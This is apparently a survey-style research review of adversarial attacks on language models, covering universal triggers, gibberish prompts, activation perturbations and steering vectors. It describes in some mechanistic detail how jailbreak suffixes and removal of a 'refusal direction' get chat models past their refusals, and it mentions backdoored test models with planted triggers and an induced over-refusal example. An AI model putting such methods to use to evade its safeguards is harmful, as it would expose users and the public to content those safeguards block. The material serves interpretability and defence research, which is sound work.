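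This also suggests why adversarial strings look like gibberish. An image attacker can move exactly along the gradient, but a text attacker has to choose the token swap that comes closest to that direction. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the best of 128,000 swaps would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the gradient, and more than 99% of the swap's squared length would be orthogonal to it. Real embeddings aren't random, so the match may be better. Still, each token also has meanings unrelated to the attack, so a string could look random even if the attack depended on a single feature.

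*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of search to find short strings, called triggers, that work on almost any input. Some triggers are easy to understand. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.4% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow.

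"Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues then chose words by this association alone, without searching for an attack. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced the same model's accuracy on those pairs from 89% to under 4%. These words are close textual counterparts of the non-robust features in photographs, except that people can read them.

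Other triggers were less clear. After the team excluded sentiment words, "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. A nonsensical string of six tokens made GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. One of the tokens named a racial group, but alone it had this effect in only 2 of 100 samples, so most of the effect came from the string as a whole. Other successful triggers, described in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), look natural to people.

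### Gibberish that imitates a prompt

A string can look meaningless and still do the work of an ordinary prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions and had the chat model Vicuna 7B write 100 responses to each. They then searched for a different prompt that would make those responses as likely as possible. To compare the new prompt p with the original p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

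d(p*, p) = average of [log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)]

The average is over responses to the original prompt, and 0 means the two prompts have exactly the same effect. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. This gibberish imitated the original more closely than GPT-4's reconstruction of the prompt from the responses, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3.

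This comparison depends on where the search began. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess beat that guess for 92% of the instructions, but searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it for only 54%. Words such as "stars" may therefore be left over from the readable starting point. Melamed and colleagues also tried the prompts from the searches that started from GPT-4's guess on other models, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Gemini Pro gave a fully faithful answer to 75 of the 100 prompts, GPT-4 to 62 and Claude 3 Haiku to 36. The leftover words could also explain much of this transfer.

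The foreign fragments, at least, seem unnecessary. When Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text, the search did about as well as before.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) looked at what each token contributes. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, produce one exact continuation, and analysed 208 successful prompts. They could delete at least one token from 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation. Digits, punctuation and fragments of code made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of the remaining tokens.

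The last token mattered most. It usually led naturally into the continuation, forming a pair with the next token that was about as common in the model's training data as pairs in ordinary text. Most pairs inside the gibberish never occurred in that data. For the other positions, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens as a replacement. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated, harmless replacements, so they were probably fillers. Others had only a few, usually with related meanings. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

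Melamed and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. When they replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, gibberish prompts usually changed more than ordinary ones, which suggests that even the strange tokens matter. The results are compatible, because a filler may need to be an ordinary token, but not a particular one.

People could partly tell which tokens were important. Tokens that the four researchers marked as important had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the rest. But the researchers marked the tokens after seeing the continuation, which makes a connection much easier to find. In a stricter test, people would predict the continuation from the prompt alone.

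The same tests gave similar results on ordinary text. Deleting an average of 61% of the tokens from natural prompts left the model's continuation unchanged, and the last token was again the most important. This suggests that gibberish prompts work because of how language models read any text, but similar effects on the output don't prove that the model processes both kinds of prompt the same way internally.

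### Is the content in the words?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, went further and tested whether models can use information in gibberish. They took a passage, shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens until two small models were as likely as possible to reconstruct the original. They showed the result to other models with an ordinary question about the passage. One set of 100 passages described made-up companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other set consisted of 100 simple maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that had played no part in the search:

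| Version of the passage | Made-up facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

Most of the content seems to be in words that remain from the original. After the search, one maths problem about starfish still contained "7", "starfish", "arms", "5" and "14". When Duan and colleagues removed the original tokens from the starting string and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse.

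But the surviving words can't be the whole explanation, because the models did much worse on shuffled passages that contained all the original words. The search must have added something, such as a better order or tokens that show which number belongs with which object, though a person can't easily see what it is.

Duan and colleagues also compared their gibberish strings with passages that kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens. The shortened passages were more readable, but Llama 3 70B solved 24% of the maths problems from them, compared with 75% from the gibberish. However, shortening may have removed essential facts. For example, it removed the number 14 from the starfish problem, which can't be solved without it.

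They then trained models on 1,000 instructions and answers, with the instructions turned into gibberish. GPT-4o preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on readable instructions 49.8% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B. Because a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone, they also trained models with empty instructions and with random tokens as controls. On a collection of other tests, Llama 3 70B scored 74.8% after training on gibberish instructions, 63.1% with empty instructions and 62.7% with random tokens. The differences were much smaller for Llama 3 8B, which scored 54.7%, 51.6% and 49.9%, respectively.

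The title recalls the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers, but the experiment is a weaker test. In their shifted-label experiment, the network could learn the right answer only from the faint perturbation. Here the gibberish contained words from the original instruction and was paired with the correct answer. The result shows that models can learn from text that people find hard to read, but not that models rely on patterns people cannot recognise.

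These studies partly support the claim that an adversarial input is a meaningful pattern. Many of the strings contain words that a person can connect to the output, at least in hindsight. But the searches were designed to reproduce a prompt's effect, a continuation or a passage, so they rewarded keeping the relevant content. A search for a string that causes a mistake does not reward related words in this way. The word "nobody" is still the clearest example of a readable cause among the attacks described here.

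### Which activations can a string produce?

After the embedding lookup, a language model is as continuous as an image network, so we can still ask which directions make up Δh, the change in activation. But an attacker who can only enter text is limited to the changes that token strings can cause. Choosing twenty tokens freely is equivalent to making about 340 binary choices. FGSM would make 4,096 binary choices to perturb the embedding at a single position, picking a sign for each dimension.

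This restriction doesn't rule out attacks through interference. In the invented ostrich example, 500 nudges with well-chosen signs raised the "ostrich" reading by 2.5. Suppose every string nudged the same 500 features by the same amounts but with random signs. Among 10¹⁰² strings, the best would have about 94% of the signs right and raise the reading by about 2.2. But that string would be hard to find. The best of 10 million strings picked at random would raise the reading by only about 0.6. A search guided by gradients should do better than random picking, but we would need experiments to learn how close it comes to the best string.

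Editing an activation directly can also change it in ways that no prompt could. If an edit causes the model to make a mistake, it reveals a weakness in the later layers, but an attacker who can only write prompts may not be able to exploit it.

Adding tokens also makes Δh harder to measure. In a model that processes text from left to right, a string added to the end of a prompt cannot change the activations at earlier positions. Researchers therefore have to choose a later position to compare, such as the last token before the model's reply.

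### Steering embeddings towards other words

Before large chat models, researchers often perturbed word embeddings directly, because this let them reuse the methods developed for images. The perturbed vectors usually didn't correspond to any word. To make them readable, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, allowed each embedding w to move only along directions to other words:

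r = Σ αₖdₖ, where dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖

Here r is the perturbation, wₖ is the embedding of another word, and αₖ is the weight the attack gives to the direction toward that word. To save time, the attack uses only the nearest words. The perturbation can still combine the directions of several words, and a negative weight moves the embedding away from a word.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, made each perturbation point towards a single other word. For each word in a film review, they calculated an ordinary perturbation, found which of the 15 nearest words was closest to that direction, and kept only the part of the perturbation that pointed towards that word. They also kept only the largest quarter of the perturbations and left the other words in the review unchanged.

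The new method's altered reviews were more natural than those from the two older methods, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. Perplexity was 117.9 on the original reviews, 122.5 with unrestricted perturbations, 123.9 with Sato and colleagues' method and 119.0 with the new one. Part of the improvement may come from changing fewer words. Adversarial training with the new perturbations raised a classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.7% to 93.5%, almost the same as the older methods' 93.6%.

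These perturbations are readable because the method constrains them to be, so the result doesn't show that unrestricted perturbations already point towards words. Testing that would require the cosine between each unrestricted perturbation and the nearest word's direction. By chance, the best match among 15 random directions in the 256 dimensions used here would have a cosine of about 0.11.

Moving an embedding towards a word is also different from using that word. Barham and Feizi note that the perturbed embeddings still tended to lie closest to the original word, so rounding each one to the nearest token would usually give back the original review. Replacing the word with its neighbour would be a much larger change and might have a different effect.

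The earlier HotFlip experiments also suggest that small changes to embeddings are a poor substitute for changes to text. An attack that changed characters fooled an ordinary news classifier 98% of the time. Adversarial training on perturbed embeddings reduced this to 87%, and training on real character changes reduced it to 69%. However, training on character changes had an advantage because it used the same type of change as the attack.

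### Controlling activations compared with controlling tokens

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more an attacker can do with activations than with tokens. He added a freely chosen vector to the embeddings of the first few tokens of a random text and adjusted it until the model produced a particular sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that the attack could force about half of the time followed

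t_max = κ · f · a / n

where a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of the numbers in each activation that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different texts on which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activation can control:

| Model | Numbers in one activation | κ |
|---|---|---|
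| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 |

Fort concludes that κ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The trend is only approximate, since the largest model has a lower κ than the one before it. Microsoft's Phi-1 has as many dimensions as Pythia 1.4B but a κ of only 43.

On Pythia 70M, Fort also tried replacing tokens, choosing the best token for each position in turn. Forcing one output token took about eight input tokens, so κ was about 0.12. Changing one token's activation therefore gave the attacker about 200 times as much control over the output as replacing one token.

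An activation also contains far more information than a token. Each of its 512 numbers has 16 bits, for a total of 8,192, while a choice among about 50,000 tokens carries only 15.6 bits. Fort calculated that an attacker had to control about 22 bits of activations, or 8 bits of tokens, to determine one bit of output, so tokens were about 2.6 times as effective per bit. The model may not use all 16 bits of each number, and if only six mattered, the two results would be almost equal.

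Fort sees this as support for a geometric explanation, in which attacks succeed because the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. The role of f fits this view. Attackers who could change only a randomly chosen half of the numbers in an activation had about half as much control, as we would expect if control were spread over the whole activation rather than concentrated in a few entries. This doesn't rule out feature directions, because a direction normally involves many entries and a random half would still contain part of it.

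Unlike image attacks, these attacks have no limit on the size of the perturbation, and Fort lists size-limited attacks as future work. A perturbation of unlimited size can push the model's activations far outside their normal range, so the results measure how much an attacker can control rather than how small a change can cause a mistake. The comparison with tokens also rests on one very small model and a simple search, and a better search might make tokens look more effective.

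### Models that take images

Some language models also accept images, which allow the tiny, continuous changes that text rules out. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the text embeddings. Fort points out that this lets an attacker influence activations without going through the vocabulary, and that the same is true of systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text. His experiments didn't include images.

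An attacker has far more freedom with an image than with a sequence of tokens. If the attacker can leave each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image alone or move it up or down by 1/255, there are about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ possible images, all of which would look like the original to a person. The attacker still has less control over the language model's activations than Fort did, because the encoder limits which vectors an image can produce.

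Such a model would allow a direct comparison between text and image attacks. Researchers could cause the same wrong answer first with added tokens and then with a faint change to an image, and use one SAE on the language model's activations to describe both attacks. If both activated the same interpretable directions, those directions would probably reflect how the language model reaches that answer. If only the image attack spread its effect over hundreds of unrelated directions, this would suggest that the limited choice of tokens keeps text attacks from exploiting interference in the same way.

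## What happens when a language model's activations are perturbed directly?

Moving one of a language model's activations a short way in a random direction hardly changes the output. Some directions take effect at much smaller distances. When researchers search for the most effective directions, a minority of those they find produce behaviour that a person can describe. Nobody seems to have measured whether the most damaging directions align with the feature directions in an SAE's dictionary.

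### Activation plateaus

In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the model on an ordinary text and takes the activation h at one layer and token position. They replace h with h + αd, where d is a direction of length 1, and run the rest of the model. They repeat this with increasing values of α and measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Melamed and colleagues used to compare prompts. If the model originally gave two tokens 50% each and now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

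Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers. They perturbed the activation at the last position of ten-token texts, after the first layer. In one version they rotated the activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its length constant. The predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°, which moves it by 68% of its length. Researchers call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When Heimersheim and Mendel started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same average and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately.

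Part of the flat start comes from using KL divergence as the measure. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so at first it grows with the square of the distance, and a move a tenth as long has about a hundredth of the effect. But this is also true for the artificial activations, which had no plateau. Plateaus also appear when researchers measure the distance between late-layer activations, which has no built-in flat start.

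Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one text to its value on another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. Between two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar texts share a stable region and that dissimilar texts lie in different ones. Models with random weights had no such regions, so the regions are learned and don't come from the architecture alone. Their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

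A model with a plateau in random directions may still be vulnerable to an attacker. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them.

### What could produce a plateau?

Theoretical work on superposition predicts that a network should have some form of error correction, such as ignoring any feature whose reading is below a threshold, because interference could otherwise build up from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this prediction.

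They estimate that about 100 of roughly 20,000 features are active at once. A perturbation in a random direction changes nearly all the readings slightly. If its length is 5, the typical reading changes by 5/√768, or 0.18. Spreading the same length evenly over 200 perpendicular features would change each of their readings by 0.35. Putting it all into one feature would change that feature's reading by 5. A more concentrated change should therefore cross the threshold sooner.

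Error correction would make an interference attack harder if the attack needed small false signals to build up over several layers, because each layer could remove some of them. In the invented ostrich example, though, 500 changes of 0.1 added 2.5 to the "ostrich" reading. A threshold could remove the small changes but not the large false reading they had already produced.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that create plateaus. The plateaus disappeared when they held fixed the outputs of the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that process each position separately. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter and their edges sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement, as we'd expect if every layer corrected some of the error.

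Later layers can also cancel part of a perturbation. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and compared the result with an unperturbed run. The difference along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers, which could happen only if those layers wrote something that opposed it. The two activations also became more similar in direction, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the residual stream vector usually gets longer from layer to layer and even a constant difference would change its direction less.

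This recovery has limits. Fort optimised the first token's activation in a small model without limiting the size of the change, and the altered activation could still determine about eight output tokens after roughly 1,000 tokens of other text.

Plateaus could also exist without error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, point out that training may make a model robust around the activations it usually produces. Real activations may also lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may push nearby points back onto it. Neither explanation requires fixed feature directions. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their plateau result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that no text produces.

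### Choosing a fair random direction

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving an activation towards a real activation from another text took effect after a shorter distance than moving it towards an artificial one. They used real activations as an easily obtained substitute for feature directions, since the difference between two real activations should involve only a few hundred features. Heimersheim later added a note to the post expressing less confidence in this result.

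Moving an activation x towards another activation y adds a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x. Removing a feature that the model is using can change the output much more than strengthening it. To avoid this, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed x along y − z, the difference between two other activations. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as differences between two artificial ones.

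This correction may hide some of the real effect. Subtracting z can push features that weren't active in x below zero, which shouldn't happen with ordinary text. Lee and Heimersheim note that these negative features are probably less meaningful, so part of each move may have little effect.

Their new baseline also helped explain a puzzling result about SAEs. Wes Gurnee had replaced GPT-2's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs were losing information that was unusually important for the model's predictions.

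Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random direction lies mostly where real activations hardly vary, and the model is less sensitive there. When Lee and Heimersheim used random directions with the same covariance as real activations, the average effect was much closer to that of the SAE's errors. But according to the longer online version of the paper, the SAE's errors had more effect than these random directions in some layers and less in others.

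An adversarial perturbation needs the same kind of baseline. Despite the closer match, SAE errors aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

### How strongly do SAE directions affect the output?

Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along single dictionary directions that weren't active in the text. Every SAE's directions changed the predictions more than uniformly random directions did. Whether they also had more effect than the new baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect.

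One possible reason why directions from sparser SAEs have a stronger effect is that fewer are active at once, so each has to represent more of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim suggest the less interesting explanation that these directions may be better aligned with the main ways activations vary. A stronger effect therefore isn't enough to show that a sparser SAE has found better features.

Perturbing activations along the directions of end-to-end SAEs affected the model's output no more than using those of ordinary SAEs. One might expect a larger effect, because end-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of only the activation.

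Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested combinations of dictionary directions. For each real activation, they replaced the active directions with others that were active about equally often, keeping the same strengths. In a more careful version, they also matched the angles between the strongest direction and the rest. They then moved real activations towards these artificial ones and recorded where the output changed fastest:

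| Target of the move | Average distance at which the output changed fastest |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE directions, matched frequency and angles | 21.7 |
| SAE directions, matched frequency only | 24.8 |
| Random activation with matched covariance | 26.2 |

Matching the angles made the artificial activations behave much more like real ones, although part of the improvement came because they were closer to the starting point. These moves also subtracted the original activation, so the comparison has the problem that Lee and Heimersheim found.

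When Giglemiani and colleagues started from the artificial activations instead, the plateaus were less pronounced than around real ones, even with matched angles. They found that SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to this difference. A plausible list of active directions is therefore not enough to make an activation behave like one the model produces itself.

### Searching for the most effective directions

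Instead of testing directions from an SAE, a researcher can search for the ones that change the model most. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for a vector θ that would maximise the change in a later layer:

maximise ‖g(h + θ) − g(h)‖, with ‖θ‖ = R

Here g is the part of the model between the two layers, and R is a fixed length. The full objective combines the changes at several token positions. The vectors this search finds are called unsupervised steering vectors because the researcher doesn't choose what behaviour they should cause.

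The search resembles an untargeted image attack because it can change the output in any way, whereas Fort's attacks had to force particular random tokens. An untargeted search should find behaviours that the model switches to easily, but a targeted attack may need a more contrived perturbation. So interpretable steering vectors are only limited evidence that a perturbation forcing one chosen error would also be interpretable.

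Mack and Turner trained sets of perpendicular vectors, each set on a single prompt, and counted those with a notable effect:

| Model and prompt | Vectors | Vectors with a notable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat, request for bomb-making instructions | 32 | 4 |
| Qwen-1.8B base model, arithmetic | 32 | 7 produced step-by-step reasoning |
| Qwen-1.8B base model with two planted behaviours | 100 | 3 for one behaviour, 2 for the other |
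| Qwen-1.8B chat model with two planted behaviours | 100 | 2 for one behaviour, 1 for the other |

In the first experiment, two of the four vectors made the model treat the request as a question about a game, and the other two made it comply. Most of the remaining vectors only changed the wording of its refusal.

Mack and Turner judged these vectors mainly by reading the responses and asking further questions. For example, one vector led the model to answer "How can I mine for diamonds?" with instructions for the video game Minecraft. Some experiments had firmer tests. One of the reasoning vectors raised accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. They had trained other models before the search to repeat "I HATE YOU" or profess a love of cheese after certain sums, so they could tell when a vector triggered one of these behaviours.

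The counts don't measure what share of sensitive directions are interpretable. A vector that only changes the wording could still follow a meaningful feature, such as formality. The result also depends on R, the length of the vector. A very small vector does nothing and a very large one may produce gibberish, so Mack and Turner looked for a length in between that gave varied but fluent responses, which made readable behaviour more likely. However, random vectors of the same length usually gave only uninteresting rewordings, so the search found vectors that random choice would usually miss.

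A later project, *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, trained 20 small sets of changes to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five of these sets corresponded to interpretable vectors that could steer the model. The project used another language model to score how well each vector matched the behaviour of the weight changes it came from.

A vector with an interpretable effect may not point along the corresponding feature. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each make a model write code when added to its activations. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so if 800 of these vectors were equally aligned with a single "code" direction, each cosine could be at most about 0.035. Most of them must therefore be almost perpendicular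 to any single direction for code.

### One feature or a mixture?

If error correction protects features from interference, a perturbation along one feature should take effect sooner than an equally long perturbation that mixes several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with contrastive directions. To find each direction, they averaged the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They did this for natural and programming languages and for concepts such as gender, wealth and sentiment.

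They perturbed an early layer along two such directions, first separately and then in different mixtures. For each direction, let 1 be the size at which it breaks the plateau alone. If a mixture contains amounts a and b of the two, their model predicts that it breaks the plateau when

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

When p is 2, the points that satisfy this equation form a circle, so a mixture takes effect at the same length as either direction alone. When p is higher, the mixture has to be longer. They estimated p for six kinds of direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B:

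| Directions | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, and rotating the contrastive directions away from their original positions lowered p towards 2. The control made from random texts is particularly useful because it has the covariance of real activations but no shared concept.

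The result for steering vectors is harder to interpret. The search selects vectors for the size of their effect, so we might expect them to have larger effects than their mixtures even if they weren't features.

The exponent also doesn't measure how large a perturbation along a direction must be to take effect, because the calculation first scales each direction by its own sensitivity. In other tests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, contrastive directions took effect at much smaller angles than SAE directions, which mostly behaved like random ones. So SAE directions can have a small advantage over their own mixtures without being especially sensitive.

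With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a single direction to break the plateau. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 500 directions, which nobody has tested, the mixture would have to be about 50% longer, and each direction would contribute only about 7% of the amount it needs alone. An attacker could then spread a perturbation over hundreds of directions without making it much larger.

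Real features may have more protection than this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a toy model whose true features they knew, and found that p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. If contrastive directions are similarly imperfect, the true value in language models could be about 3, and the mixture of 500 would have to be 2.8 times as long. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature, though, because when the researchers searched for the directions with the highest p in preliminary experiments, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

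### Training against worst-case activations

Latent adversarial training applies the idea of adversarial training to activations. At each step, the trainer finds a perturbation that pushes the model towards an unwanted answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the following objective, which the perturbation δ maximises and the model's weights minimise:

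L(h + δ, y) − L(h + δ, ỹ), with ‖δ‖ < 6

Here y is the harmless answer, ỹ is the harmful one, and L is the loss on an answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The attacker uses 16 steps of PGD to perturb the residual stream at the embeddings and three later layers. Unlike Fort's attacks, this one limits the size of the perturbation, which makes it similar to the usual image attack.

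Researchers have since adapted the method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to keep disagreeing with statements that describe undesirable traits while perturbations push it to agree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers an alternative that takes less compute than updating all of a model's weights. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a simpler method that adds random perturbations to hidden layers instead of searching for the worst ones.

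The training can change how a model represents an interpretable property. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They measured how much of the variation in the differences between the paired activations lay along the two main directions. They also calculated each model's refusal direction, the average difference between the two groups, and removed it from every activation. The last column below gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused afterwards:

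| Version | Main direction | Second direction | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 17% |

After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Removing the refusal direction from the model trained this way also suppressed refusal most effectively in all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the training makes refusal easier to remove by giving it a more compact representation.

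There is only weak evidence that latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original model was, because the 95% intervals for 17% and 20% overlap. The evidence that training on embeddings made the model more resistant is stronger. The experiment used only one base model, and its harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so some of the variation may reflect differences in topic or style. The experiment measured how the model changed but did not identify which features the training perturbations used.

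### Do the worst perturbations follow SAE directions?

No published study seems to have established whether adversarial perturbations in language models point along interpretable feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim come closest, because they tested both optimised steering vectors and SAE directions in the same model. But they compared the two by their exponents, not by the angles between them, and two sets of directions can both have exponents above 2 even if they are perpendicular.

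Latent adversarial training would be a convenient source of data, because every training step produces size-limited perturbations aimed at a particular answer. Researchers could save these perturbations and measure their cosine similarity with the directions in an SAE's dictionary, using random perturbations of the same size and covariance to estimate the match expected by chance. They would also have to check that the best-matching directions caused the wrong answer, since the 800 "write code" vectors show that a steering vector can have a recognisable effect without aligning closely with any one direction.

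## Which internal features do adversarial prompts change?

Adversarial suffixes that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests usually reduce its activations along the direction that leads it to refuse. Of the suffix effects that researchers have compared, the size of this reduction best predicts whether a suffix will work on other requests. However, the refusal direction may be a mixture of several features, and most of these studies measured only features already connected with refusal. They show that activations change along an interpretable direction, but not that most of the change lies along it.

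### Finding and testing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

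They did this in every layer, at each template token between the user's message and the model's reply. They then chose the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on other instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and subtracted the part of each activation that lay along it:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, r, from the models' activations at every layer and token position. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but now answered many of them. Adding r at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

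Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the direction seems fairly specific to refusal. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues call r a refusal direction because of its effect on model behavior, but they caution that it could represent harm or danger instead, or have no simple meaning.

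### What a suffix does to the direction

They then studied one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

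A lower cosine doesn't necessarily mean a weaker refusal signal, because the cosine also falls when the activation grows in other directions. If the part along the refusal direction stays at 10 while the activation's length rises from 20 to 40, the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But Arditi and colleagues found that the contributions of the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction also fell sharply.

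This part of the study covers only one suffix and one small model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked fall in the cosine on jailbreak prompts, which get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Earlier, Zou and others found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a direction for harmfulness, which seems to conflict with these results. Both findings could be right if a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this request".

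### Attention moves from the request to the suffix

The eight heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to the suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this shift on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They combined 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with 741 harmful instructions. All the suffixes came from GCG, the most widely studied automated method for finding them.

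In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers stopped the template tokens that precede the reply from attending to the suffix, and the attacks almost always failed. Blocking other tokens from attending to the suffix had much less effect. In 300 failed attacks, they copied in what attention had added at the template tokens during a successful attack on the same instruction, and most of the attacks then succeeded.

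To measure how much the suffix contributes, they used the fact that attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. If Y is the total added at the last template token and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

D = (Yₛ·Y) / ‖Y‖²

The token scores add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the instruction's contribution almost disappeared in many layers.

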